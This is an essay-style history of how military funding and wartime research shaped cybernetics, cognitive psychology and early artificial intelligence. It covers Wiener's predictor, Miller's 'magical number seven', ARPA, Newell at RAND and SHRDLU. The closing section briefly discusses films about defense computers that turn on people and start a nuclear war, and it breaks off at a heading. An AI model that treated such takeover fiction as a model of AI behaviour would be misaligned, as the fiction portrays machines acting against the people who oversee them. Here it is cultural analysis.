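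The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), the civilian body that organized much of the government's weapons research, paid for studies of operators at Harvard, Princeton, Tufts and elsewhere. This was early human factors research, the study of how people perceive, decide and err when they operate machines. Psychologists varied the friction and gearing of the controls, and had people track targets after exercise, on drugs, or while bells rang. Researchers at the Princeton laboratory also tried to identify which two of five British seamen had broken down in combat off Crete, but psychiatric evaluations, inkblot tests and electric shocks all failed to pick them out.

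Brown Alumni Magazine's *Preparing for the Push-Button War* (2007) lists other work psychologists did for the armed forces, including training height-finder operators and analyzing errors in artillery fire, and explains that "man-machine combinations" fight wars. Even with better machines, designers still had to consider the operators. When Bell's engineers reviewed a late-war system that joined a radar to an electrical director, they complained that it demanded unreasonable concentration from the crew, who had to choose among radar, telescopes and a rangefinder.

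### The anti-aircraft predictor

A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a plane, and a bomber flying at 300 miles an hour covered more than a mile and a half in that time. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, thought gunners could work out where to aim from a plane's recent movements. The NDRC gave him a contract in December 1940, and he hired an engineer, Julian Bigelow.

Their first design followed smooth curves well but oscillated violently whenever the path had a corner. Wiener decided that this conflict between sensitivity and stability was fundamental, and turned to statistics. The new design measured how closely a plane's position at one moment correlated with its positions a little earlier, and used those correlations to predict where it would go. If *x*(*t* + *h*) is where the plane will be *h* seconds from now, and *p*(*t*) is the prediction, the design makes the average of (*x*(*t*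 + *h*) − *p*(*t*))² as small as possible. During the flight, the network kept comparing its predictions with the plane's actual path and adjusting.

In July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated the machine to their sponsors. George Stibitz, a computer designer from Bell, said it gave him the feeling of having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who ran the NDRC's gun-control research, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle."

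Wiener's predictor had several faults as a weapon. Its mathematics assumed a very long record of the plane's past, but a real crew could track a target for only a few seconds before firing. Minimizing the average squared error was also the wrong goal. A shell had to burst within about ten meters of the plane, so a miss of 20 meters was as useless as a miss of 200, but the formula counted the larger miss as a hundred times worse. Najafi and Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, adds that the predictions were good for only a couple of seconds. On recorded flights, Wiener's method did only slightly better than a far simpler one by Hendrik Bode of Bell. Wiener objected that the comparison covered just two flights.

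The NDRC ended Wiener's project in January 1943. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* gives the usual reason, that the work was not practical enough. Mindell doubts that this fully explains the decision, because Wiener's two contracts cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one percent of the committee's spending on gun control. He suggests that the committee may have distrusted a left-leaning Jewish professor who disliked secrecy, but concedes that no document confirms this. Postwar engineers built much of the theory of estimation and control on Wiener's mathematics.

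### Purpose as feedback

Galison argues that the predictor mattered most for the picture of human beings it produced. Nobody on the ground could question the enemy pilot, so Wiener treated the pilot and plane together as a black box, described only by its inputs and outputs. If the plane rocked from side to side, it made no difference whether the cause was the wind, the design or a clumsy pilot. The gunner also had reaction times and delays, so Wiener described him in the same way. Galison thinks people then came to see themselves as Wiener had seen the enemy.

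In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a paper that extended the idea to purpose. They called behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A guided torpedo that turns toward a ship fits this definition. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition ruled out nothing, since even a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve ends in a definite relation to an event. Wiener and Rosenblueth replied that a torpedo differs from passive objects because it actively corrects its course. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether correcting a course is all that people mean by having a purpose.

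In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring gave Wiener a list of 14 mental functions, and Wiener undertook to reduce each to something an engineer could model with circuits. From 1946 to 1953 the Macy Foundation, a medical charity, held ten conferences at which mathematicians, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists, including Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, applied the idea of feedback to nerves, minds and societies. Wiener named the subject cybernetics in his 1948 book.

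Mindell disputes that Wiener was the first to see human operators as part of a feedback system. Hazen described the operator as a servo a year before Wiener first mentioned people as feedback elements, and the NDRC's psychologists were already at work when Wiener toured the laboratories in 1942. Wiener's writings on cybernetics almost never cite the engineers who developed feedback theory before him. Mindell's dates show that the idea was common among weapons engineers. This takes some credit from Wiener but supports Edwards's view that military work encouraged the idea.

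### Speech through noise

Edwards's other case concerns hearing. In October 1940 the NDRC asked Leo Beranek, an acoustics researcher at Harvard, to set up a laboratory. Beranek recalls in *Off the Record* that its first title was "Research on Sound in Combat Vehicles." Bombers and tanks were so loud that their crews could not understand one another over the intercom. Beranek's group worked on equipment and materials, while a sister group, the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory under the psychologist S. S. Stevens, studied the people who had to talk and listen.

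The laboratory's main method was the articulation test. A speaker reads a list of words or syllables over a circuit, listeners write down what they hear, and the score is the percentage they get right. By changing one element at a time, such as the microphone, the headset, the noise or the vocabulary, the psychologists could measure how much each one reduced intelligibility. They used these tests to choose words for a spelling alphabet that radio operators could understand in battle. The laboratory also tested commercial hearing aids for the Surgeon General, with conscientious objectors as subjects, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Davis Reveals Psycho Acoustic Research During War*.

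Much of this research came from the telephone business. Acoustics Today (2015) credits the articulation index, which predicts how much speech people will understand, to the Bell Laboratories program that Harvey Fletcher directed. Fletcher had published *Speech and Hearing* in 1929 (Allen, 1996). In a talk to the Acoustical Society of America (1995), Beranek recalled that Fletcher sat on the committee that started and oversaw Beranek's laboratory. Psychologists had already learned from a telephone company to treat a listener as the receiving end of a line before the war gave them money and an urgent problem.

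Two of the young psychologists were J. C. R. Licklider and George Miller. Licklider found that speech stays surprisingly intelligible when a circuit cuts off the peaks of the sound wave, which allowed a radio of limited power to send a louder signal. Miller wrote a secret doctoral dissertation on the opposite problem, finding the best noise for jamming the enemy's speech. In 1950 they published a study showing that listeners could still follow most of what was said when a switch turned speech on and off many times a second. That year Licklider presented such results at a Macy conference. He then moved to MIT, where he worked on the human side of air defense before going to ARPA.

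### A listener measured in bits

These experiments raised the question of what makes a word hard to hear, which could not be answered with percentages. In 1951, Miller and two colleagues showed that listeners get more words right when they know there are only a few possibilities, so the difficulty of hearing a word depends partly on which other words the speaker might have used. Claude Shannon had built his theory of communication, which he published at Bell in 1948, on the same principle. He had spent part of the war on NDRC studies of how to smooth out jerky tracking.

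The theory's unit, the bit, is the amount of information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Four alternatives take two bits, eight take three, and in general *N* equally likely alternatives take log₂ *N* bits. The measure also works for imperfect transmission. Suppose an experimenter plays one of eight tones at random. A listener who always recognizes which of four pairs the tone belongs to, but has to guess within the pair, starts with three bits of uncertainty and ends with one, so he has transmitted two bits. An engineer could do the same calculation for a telephone line.

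Miller applied information theory in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). In an experiment by Irwin Pollack, listeners heard a tone and answered with its assigned number, and Pollack then gave the correct answer. The tones ran from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second in equal logarithmic steps. Listeners made no mistakes with two or three tones, few with four, and many with five or more. As Pollack raised the number of tones from 2 to 14, the input information rose from 1 bit to 3.8 bits, but the information listeners transmitted leveled off at about 2.5 bits. Miller called this limit the listener's channel capacity.

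A capacity of 2.5 bits means that people can reliably sort tones into about six classes, since 2^2.5 is about 5.7. They can hear much smaller differences when two tones come one after the other, but they struggle to name a tone they hear alone. If 14 tones covered Pollack's whole range, neighboring tones were almost half an octave apart, and listeners still confused them. On average, a listener's answer would narrow the 14 possibilities to two or three.

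Other senses gave similar limits. Listeners transmitted about 2.3 bits about loudness, tasters 1.9 bits about the saltiness of water, and observers 3.25 bits about the position of a pointer on a line. Measuring in bits let Miller compare hearing with taste, which percentages or decibels could not do. Some of his figures came from an Air Force laboratory that had measured how well people judge visual displays, and in a footnote he acknowledged the support of the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory under a Navy contract.

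### From a channel to a program

Miller found that bits were a poor measure of the capacity of immediate memory. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which hold roughly 23 bits. An English word chosen from a list of a thousand holds about ten bits, so a memory with a fixed capacity in bits should hold two or three words, but people remember about five. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of "chunks," or familiar units, however much information each contains.

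A person can remember more by putting more into each chunk. Eighteen binary digits are too many to repeat after one hearing, but a listener who groups them in threes and gives each of the eight possible groups a name from 0 to 7 has only six digits to remember. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced such grouping on himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Miller thought that judgment and memory had quite different limits, and suspected that the recurring number seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence." Harvard's Department of Psychology, in its page on *George Armitage Miller*, instead says that three very different tasks pointed to the same answer, about seven.

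This result weakens the picture of a person as a channel. Engineers judge a channel by how much of a message it preserves, but Smith was changing the message according to a rule, and what he could remember depended on the rule. To explain that, a psychologist has to describe the steps a person takes. A computer program is also a sequence of steps, so it could serve as a theory of those steps, which the psychologist could test by running the program.

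In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) recalls growing frustrated with information theory because its probabilities explained little about the processes that produced them. He dates the conception of cognitive science to September 11, 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at MIT. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic. Their paper was subtitled "A Complex Information Processing System," according to the University at Buffalo's *Introduction to Cognitive Science*. The linguist Noam Chomsky presented a theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about overcoming the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that experimental psychology, linguistics and computer simulation were parts of a larger whole.

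Newell also links operator research to artificial intelligence more directly. In the early 1950s he worked at RAND, a research organization that the Air Force supported, on experiments in which crews ran a mock air-defense center. He programmed a calculator to print simulated radar maps for the crews. Simon, a consultant there, later said that seeing a machine print maps helped convince him that computers could handle symbols of any kind. The military experiment thus contributed to the logic program, but the program's methods owed more to formal logic and to Simon's studies of how people make decisions in organizations.

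### How much of it was military?

Edwards calls the research on gunners and communications circuits the "first steps" toward theories of thought that would apply to any device, whether a brain or a computer. Miller's account supports much of this. He wrote that many of the people interested in the mind in 1956 were drawing on work that began during the war: servo theory, information theory, computers, and signal-detection theory, which grew out of the problem of telling a plane from noise on a radar screen. The payrolls and contracts are also on record. But Miller was listing techniques, and people can use a technique from a weapons laboratory without sharing the laboratory's purposes. In a passage that Talbott quotes, Edwards presents the closed world as the kind of warfare and politics that suits "minds conceived as information processors." No contract or letter records that connection,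 which Edwards infers from the resemblance between the two.

Many of the techniques were also older than the war. Reviewing *Between Human and Machine*, the book Mindell based on his thesis, Haigh (2003) contrasts Mindell with Galison and Edwards, who had presented Wiener's wartime work as a break with the past. Mindell describes several engineering traditions coming together, and he found many of Shannon's key ideas among telephone engineers of the 1920s. This makes it harder to credit the concepts to the Cold War. It does less to weaken the case for military influence, because two of the four traditions Mindell follows, naval gunnery and the Sperry company's control systems, depended heavily on the military.

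Galison does not claim that the outcome was inevitable. He thinks the ideas spread because thousands of scientists and engineers left war work familiar with feedback and black boxes. He also points out that Wiener wanted to extend behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied behavior and excluded mental states. Miller and his colleagues wanted to bring mental states back. Because these two lines of wartime research led to opposite views of the mind, it is hard to say that military needs dictated either one.

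In a 1999 article on Miller, language and the computer metaphor of mind, Hunter Crowther-Heyck puts the computer at the center of Miller's change of view. This is closer to Edwards's position, but it allows the computer to have influenced psychologists regardless of why it was built. Jamie Cohen-Cole offers a different political history in *The Open Mind* (2014). In his account, American intellectuals of the Cold War admired flexible, creative thinkers and saw them as the opposite of conformists and authoritarians. Cognitive psychologists made this ideal thinker, who looked much like a good scientist, their model of human nature. Like Edwards, Cohen-Cole finds Cold War politics in the new psychology, but he emphasizes autonomy rather than control. His account fits the Harvard Center for Cognitive Studies better. Miller founded it in 1960 with Jerome Bruner, a social psychologist who studied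 the strategies people use in thinking, with money from the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation. McGeorge Bundy, the dean who gave them space, soon became President Kennedy's national security adviser, but that coincidence is not evidence of military influence.

Chomsky's work is a good test of how much sponsors determine the results of the research they fund. The Army, Navy and Air Force all helped pay for the research behind his *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which argued against the model of language that Miller had taken from communications engineering. In that model, Shannon had treated English as a chain in which each word depends on a limited number of words before it. Chomsky showed that no such chain can capture English grammar. In "the gunner who saw the planes was tired," the verb "was" agrees with "gunner," not with "planes," and a speaker can keep nesting clauses between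 subject and verb, so no fixed number of preceding words is enough. Miller gave up Shannon's model for Chomsky's rules.

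## How far did military money shape early AI?

Chomsky's case shows that a historian can't infer much about a piece of work from its sponsor, and the same caution applies to artificial intelligence. Edwards's account contains three claims about the field: the armed forces paid for it, they chose its problems, and military purposes shaped its ideas. The evidence that they paid is overwhelming from 1962 on. The evidence that they chose the problems is mixed, and the evidence that military purposes shaped the ideas is the weakest.

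### Who paid

Most histories date the field from the summer of 1956, when John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, held a workshop on making machines think. He chose the name "artificial intelligence" for it. He wrote the proposal with Shannon, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Marvin Minsky, a mathematician whose doctoral thesis was about neural networks. In September 1955 they submitted it to the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity whose director for natural sciences, Warren Weaver, had run the wartime research on aiming guns.

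The Rockefeller Foundation was wary of McCarthy's request, which the Rockefeller Archive Center records as $13,500 for two months. Robert Morison, who directed the foundation's work in biology and medicine, offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble." In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000 and doubted that the participants had spent even the $7,500, because most had already made summer plans. IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND supported their own researchers.

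At least one reviewer of *The Closed World* has credited the Dartmouth workshop to the Navy. The Navy did sponsor symposia on "automatic programming" in 1954 and 1956, which Talbott mentions in his notes on the book, but those were about compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, attributes the Dartmouth money to philanthropy and industry, not government. This is right about the grant, but some of the participants had ties to military funding. RAND depended on Air Force money, and Newell and Simon had developed their logic program there with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw. Apart from Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, they were the only participants with results from a working program. McCarthy had also taken the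 idea of a summer study partly from one that RAND had held on a defense topic.

Military funding was more evident in other AI work of the 1950s. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on Newell and Simon's program, the Logic Theorist. The Navy supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, early neural networks that learned from examples. When Minsky and McCarthy wanted to start an AI project at MIT, they asked Jerome Wiesner, who directed a military-funded laboratory. He verbally agreed to give them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of his graduate students.

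Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that military funding did not make AI exceptional. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of all federal research and development money in the 1950s. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, made few grants for computing research, so people who needed a large computer had few alternatives to military funding.

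In 1962 ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office under Licklider, and funding grew greatly. The largest early beneficiary was Project MAC at MIT, which developed time-sharing, a way of switching a computer among many users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or roughly $770,000 a year, a hundred times the Rockefeller grant.

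McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and started a laboratory there. ARPA raised Stanford's allocation in 1965, which allowed the university to upgrade its computers and launch five large AI projects. In the 1950s, Newell and Simon had worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University) with Air Force and Navy money and a Carnegie Foundation grant that Newell remembered as $40,000. He later wrote that nothing like ARPA's support had been in their "wildest imaginings." Haigh writes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford.

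The Pentagon's spending on AI was tiny by military standards. SAGE cost about $2 billion in 1962, more than two thousand times what Project MAC spent on AI in a year. The Pentagon could therefore be the main funder of AI without paying close attention to it.

### What Licklider wanted

ARPA's interest in AI grew out of a military problem, command and control. In June 1961 the Pentagon's research chief gave ARPA the task of improving it, and ARPA commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advised the Pentagon. The study group named automated command and control as the ultimate goal. It also warned that people commonly overrated what computers could do, and that for the time being commanders and their staffs would have to process most of the information themselves. It listed pattern perception, concept formation, problem solving and learning among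 the useful lines of basic research. Military advisers had therefore put much of AI's subject matter on ARPA's agenda before Licklider joined the agency.

Licklider arrived with his own agenda. In a 1957 manuscript, "The Truly SAGE System," he had imagined centers where scientists and engineers would share a large computer, draw and type on its displays, and exchange information with other centers over telecommunication lines. He modeled this network on the SAGE air-defense system. But SAGE's operators all followed one procedure, and Licklider wanted people to use the same machine in different ways for their own problems. In 1958 he complained to the Air Force that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine," because its operators mostly did jobs that had turned out to be impractical for the computer.

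Edwards argues that military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision of interactive computing. The manuscript is good evidence for that, since Licklider started from SAGE and the Air Force supported his work on the idea. However, he wanted to improve scientific thinking.

Licklider's ARPA spending reflects this mixture. The 1961 study did not mention time-sharing, yet eight of the first nine organizations he funded worked on it. Four of the nine also received money for AI: Minsky's group, McCarthy's group, Newell's group, and the System Development Corporation, a RAND spinoff that trained air-defense crews and programmed SAGE. In April 1963 he sent the researchers an eight-page memo addressed to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network." He spent three pages on how an experimental psychologist might use a network of computers. Toward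 the end he assured them that the military greatly needed solutions to most of the problems they would meet.

Licklider could direct research firmly when he cared about it. When Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, asked for money to build an interactive workstation around a local computer, Licklider told him to connect a display to a time-shared machine hundreds of miles away in Santa Monica instead. Engelbart remembered the first year as very unproductive. Licklider had imposed his own preference for time-sharing, which no general had asked for. It suited command and control poorly, because commanders need fast, detailed displays that early time-shared machines could not support.

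Licklider was more careful about AI itself. According to the National Research Council's history, he asserted in 1964 that AI was a key to advanced command and control. In the paper itself, he said only that AI researchers were working on problems that "happen to be relevant and basic" to command and military intelligence, and that their tools promised to be useful. He had been telling the Air Force since 1958 that machines would need another 10 to 20 years before they could do much military thinking alone. His successor, Ivan Sutherland, expected fuller automation and predicted that computers would one day sense and act on the world directly rather than wait for a person at a console.

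Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, who wrote the standard history of the office, give its military mission more weight. Norberg's summary of that history, *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (1997), states that the office selected its programs to solve bottlenecks in command and control. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* adds that in the 1960s the office often interpreted military usefulness broadly, reasoning that whatever was good for the nation would be good for the agency. These descriptions are compatible. If the bottleneck is that people find computers hard to use, research on language, vision, graphics or problem solving can all count as removing it.

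Researchers who received military money remember great freedom. ARPA funded its favored groups without formal competitive review and without requiring specific products. Minsky claimed that Defense Department money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education Department would have been. McCarthy, who had grown up in a communist family, made five visits to the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT and became a critic of the field, wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master." Haigh thinks of the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions.

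People who took the Pentagon's money had a reason to remember themselves as independent. Agre had less of that motive, so his testimony is more useful than Minsky's. But even if everyone's memory is accurate, a sponsor can influence a field without giving instructions, by choosing people who already work on what it wants and funding them far better than their rivals. ARPA's choices helped to put McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon at the head of the three leading American laboratories, and all four preferred programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Their students then dominated the conferences. This is the best argument that military money affected AI's direction, but it does not show that the sponsors preferred rules to neural networks, since the Navy had paid for the perceptron.

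### When the sponsor asked for more

ARPA began to manage AI research more closely at the end of the 1960s. Lawrence Roberts, who became director of its computing office in 1969, divided the office's AI spending into formal programs that he had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. That year, as public anger over the Vietnam War grew, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Defense Department to support basic research only if it had a "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. Haigh dates the legislation restricting ARPA to 1973. Funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie did not fall much, but ARPA began to ask for interim reports and tangible results, and researchers felt constrained.

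The researchers' complaints suggest that ARPA had not been directing them toward military problems before the amendment, since otherwise a rule that demanded military relevance would have changed little. The amendment's supporters thought that the military had too much power over universities, but their rule led the military to fund research more closely tied to military needs.

Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, shows how the two periods differed. The institute's AI center, founded in 1966, set out to develop automatons that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment," which sounds like battlefield scouting. The researchers built a wheeled machine that moved through a few tidy rooms and pushed boxes. To make it work, they had to develop methods of planning and computer vision that other researchers went on using. But when the sponsors later expected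 something closer to a usable system, critics attacked the program despite those achievements.

ARPA managed its speech program more closely from the beginning, choosing the problem and setting the targets. In 1971 Roberts wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 English words from any speaker. An advisory group that included Newell and Licklider recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years. In 1976 HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came closest to the targets and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems, and some ARPA managers thought the program had failed. The agency was dissatisfied and did not fund the planned second phase.

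In the autumn of 1983, a few months after Reagan proposed his missile shield, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative. Much of the work was organized around three applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the program over ten years, according to its main history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002). Its planners now started from military machines and worked out what research they would need, whereas Licklider had funded researchers and then explained why their work might help the military.

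Edwards notes that the new plans also politicized computer scientists. In 1984 some of them founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility to oppose aspects of the missile shield and Strategic Computing. In *The Closed World* Edwards argues that ARPA's influence made AI part of the effort to enclose the United States in "an impenetrable bubble of high technology." That description fits 1983 well, but it is less accurate for 1963, when Licklider was promising the Pentagon very little from AI and the researchers at MIT were working on logic, language and games. AI's leaders took money from the later program, but that program cannot explain ideas the field had developed 20 years earlier.

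### From radar screens to logic

Newell's career is the best place to look for a military influence on the ideas themselves, because he came to AI through RAND's mock air-defense center. He described this to the historian Norberg in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991).

When Newell arrived at RAND, J. D. Williams, the head of the mathematics division, told him that he had bought all of Newell's time for the year and was giving it back. Newell began with experiments on small groups, in which people sat behind partitions and solved a problem by passing messages. His summer subjects included the logician Stephen Kleene and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. They each worked out separately what everyone ought to do, and did it. Newell concluded that he needed a setting too complex for clever people to work out by reasoning.

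His colleagues chose air defense. They copied flight plans and traffic from a real stretch of airspace, and crews of 20 or more sat in front of simulated radar displays for eight hours a day, for as long as a month. Planners had used simple formulas to estimate that a center could track perhaps 15 planes. As the experimenters added planes, the crews learned which ones they could ignore, and their capacity rose far beyond that estimate. The Air Force was impressed enough to adopt simulated exercises for its own crews.

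From the start, Newell and Shaw used computing equipment to print the crews' radar maps, which meant arranging symbols on a page, and they had little interest in arithmetic. In November 1954 Oliver Selfridge visited from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and described a program that recognized patterns. Newell called the talk a "conversion experience." He saw that a computer could process any kind of information and adapt as it went. He explained the idea to Shaw that afternoon, and over the weekend he designed a similar system to model the people in the air-defense center.

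The first computer model of thinking that Newell planned was of military operators, and he got the idea from a visitor whose laboratory existed to build air defenses. This is stronger evidence for Edwards than any budget figure. But Newell did not continue with the model. Within about a year he was working on chess and logic with Simon and Shaw, and by the summer of 1956 they had the Logic Theorist.

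The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backward from the statement it was trying to prove, because the number of possible sequences of steps grows too quickly to try them all. To prove a statement B, it could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A, continuing until it reached something it already knew. Newell and Simon called such shortcuts heuristics, or rules of thumb that often help but can fail.

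A programmer cannot know in advance how many subproblems a program like this will create or how long each formula will be, but early computers required programmers to reserve a fixed block of memory for everything. Newell, Simon and Shaw therefore developed list processing, in which each item is stored with the location of the next, so a list can grow or be reordered without moving the other items. McCarthy's LISP, which he started later, in the fall of 1958, combined list processing with features of Fortran, IBM's language for scientific calculation, and a way of defining functions in terms of themselves. It became a standard language of AI research.

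Newell told Norberg that the invention of list processing was "totally internally driven," meaning that each step solved a technical problem raised by the previous one. He conceded that he had only an insider's view. Still, his explanation is convincing for list processing, because anyone who wanted a computer to do logic would have faced the same difficulty with memory.

Early AI had other influences in the same years. Carnegie's business school, where Newell joined Simon, was trying to make management a science, and Simon was also using control theory to run a paint factory. For some time Newell and Simon's applied work was called "heuristic programming," a set of methods for industrial decisions too messy for mathematics. Licklider later adopted the term for his own program at ARPA.

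### Worlds made of blocks

The most ambitious part of Edwards's argument depends on the idea of a microworld. He writes that the miniature closed worlds of "disembodied AI" were "nested within and abstractly mirroring the larger world outside." Elsewhere he claims "strong, concrete connections" between American global power and the microworlds of simulation and AI. The people and money that moved between air defense and AI are connections of that kind, but it is harder to show that the form of the programs also came from air defense.

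The most famous microworld program is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote as a doctoral student at MIT around 1970. It simulated a table with colored blocks, pyramids and a box, and an arm that could move them. A person typed instructions and questions in English, and the program moved the objects on a display and typed replies.

Suppose a green pyramid stands on a red block, and someone asks SHRDLU to put the red block in the box. The program analyzes the grammar, searches its list of objects for one that fits "the red block," and sets the goal of having that block in the box. The arm must grasp the block to move it, but it can't grasp a block with something on top. So the program sets another goal of clearing the block, finds an empty spot on the table, and moves the pyramid there first. Because it keeps a record of its goals, it can answer if asked why it moved the pyramid.

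SHRDLU also used its knowledge of the table to understand sentences. "Put the pyramid on the block in the box" might refer to a pyramid that is already on a block, or to a block that is already in the box, and the program could check which of these existed. This was an advance on programs that handled grammar without any information about what the words referred to, and it led many people to think a computer might soon converse about anything.

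SHRDLU worked because Winograd had specified everything in its world. If its records contained no green cone, there was no green cone. Nothing moved unless the arm moved it, nothing broke, and "block" never meant a part of a city. A larger subject would have removed all these guarantees. To understand "pick up," a program for ordinary life would have to know that people pick up boxes, children, languages and illnesses, and what happens in each case. Winograd later recalled that he had worked out his famous sample dialogue line by line and had never tried to make the program reliable enough for other people to use.

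Even with blocks, the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. If only the order within each stack matters, and not where the stacks sit on the table, three different blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in almost 59 million. SHRDLU avoided searching through so many arrangements because Winograd had written procedures that determined its next step, but this approach requires someone to write procedures for every new kind of object and for the ways objects interact. In the 1970s, AI researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity to planning, reasoning and games, and found that most of their central problems belonged to a class with no known method that stayed fast as the problems grew.

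The simulated table in Winograd's SHRDLU clearly resembles the screens in a SAGE center. In both, a computer held a simplified map of objects, and somebody gave orders by referring to the map. But SAGE's map was supposed to match a sky full of aircraft that its designers did not control, and jamming or a mistaken identification could make it wrong. SHRDLU's map described no outside world that it could get wrong. Edwards calls the closed world of command a leaky container, but the blocks world could not leak until somebody tried to use its methods elsewhere. A researcher who wanted to mirror a battle would also have had to include an opponent.

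Winograd's laboratory gave its own reasons for using blocks. Its codirectors, Minsky and Papert (1972), wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* that blocks and children's stories suited the study of common sense better than the puzzles, games and theorems of early AI. Seymour Papert had worked with the child psychologist Jean Piaget, and he and Minsky compared their programs with the way children describe things. They asked a five-year-old to draw a cube, and he drew a square face with other faces around it. When they showed him the usual slanted drawing, he said it was no good because "Cubes aren't slanted!" They argued that his drawing kept more of what he knew about cubes, such as that every face is a square, and that people may see using descriptions rather than pictures.

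ARPA and the National Science Foundation helped pay for this research, and the Office of Naval Research monitored the contract. The researchers' stated reasons concern children and vision, and the blocks were a move toward ordinary life after a decade of chess and logic. The laboratory also used real blocks with cameras and mechanical hands, so "disembodied" is a poor description of its program as a whole. Edwards could reply that researchers don't always recognize the politics in their own assumptions. This is true, but then their stated reasons can't support his claim either, and he needs some other way to test it.

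Some early AI work had no direct military sponsor. At Bell Laboratories in 1950, Shannon published two papers on how to program a computer to play chess. At IBM, Samuel worked on checkers. Minsky suggested geometry as a subject at Dartmouth, because a program could use a diagram to guide its reasoning, and Rochester took the idea back to IBM. By 1959, Herbert Gelernter's program there was proving geometry theorems. Both companies had large military contracts, but the researchers themselves chose chess, checkers and geometry, each a small domain with fixed rules. IBM tolerated the work more than it encouraged it, and turned against AI around 1960. The preference for closed domains therefore appeared before ARPA funded the field, and in laboratories where no military sponsor had asked for it.

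Technical convenience explains much of early AI's preference for formal problems. Defense Media Network attributes the early interest in chess to its being hard for people to play but easy for a programmer to describe. Logic had an older version of the same idea. Zach (2006), in *Dartmouth AI Conference 50 Years Ago*, points to a passage in the 1955 proposal on the "size of a calculation." The four organizers called a problem well-defined if a machine could test whether a proposed answer was valid. One could always solve such a problem by trying every possible answer in order, so the difficulty was to find a more efficient method. A theorem, a chess problem and a table of blocks all meet this condition or can be made to, but a war does not, because nobody can list the possible answers or check one mechanically.

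Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, allows for a looser connection. He thinks AI undoubtedly benefited from a general faith in abstraction and modeling among scientific and political elites, which some historians call Cold War rationality. On this view, the war room and the microworld did not produce each other, but both appealed to people who trusted formal models. Newell knew that culture well, having gone to Princeton to study game theory, the mathematics of conflict that RAND made famous. He told Norberg, however, that the theory had not excited him much once he was at RAND.

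The founders were also unhappy with closed domains, which Edwards's formula does not predict. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), after working on the Logic Theorist, a more general problem-solving program and a chess program, Newell increasingly concentrated on the limitations and inflexibility that kept such models from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still working on that problem in the last decade of his life, with a system called Soar.

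## What do films about machine takeover show, on this reading?

Few Americans saw the inside of a SAGE center or a proof by the Logic Theorist, but millions saw films about military computers that turn on people. In his essay on cyberspace, Edwards writes that facts about military computing and autonomous machines "give credibility to fictions of mechanical subjectivity," meaning stories in which a machine has a point of view. The fictions in turn "give coherence to the facts." A newspaper reader in 1983 could have read about false missile warnings at NORAD, a plan to shoot down missiles from space and a program to build self-driving military vehicles, and seen no connection among them. A film about a defense computer that starts a nuclear war would have connected them.

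### How Edwards reads a story

Edwards takes most of his questions from the study of drama. He looks first at where a story happens. On film, a closed world usually consists of rooms, tunnels, vehicles and city streets at night, and any forest or mountain is the green world.

He also asks which characters count as persons, since cyborg discourse makes that uncertain. In *Alien* (1979), a spaceship's crew believe one of their colleagues is human until a fight tears him open and reveals that he is an android. He had shown little concern for the others, which had seemed like a scientist's coldness and now seems like a machine's. Finally, Edwards looks at the ending, especially whether anyone escapes and what the survivors have become.

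### The Terminator

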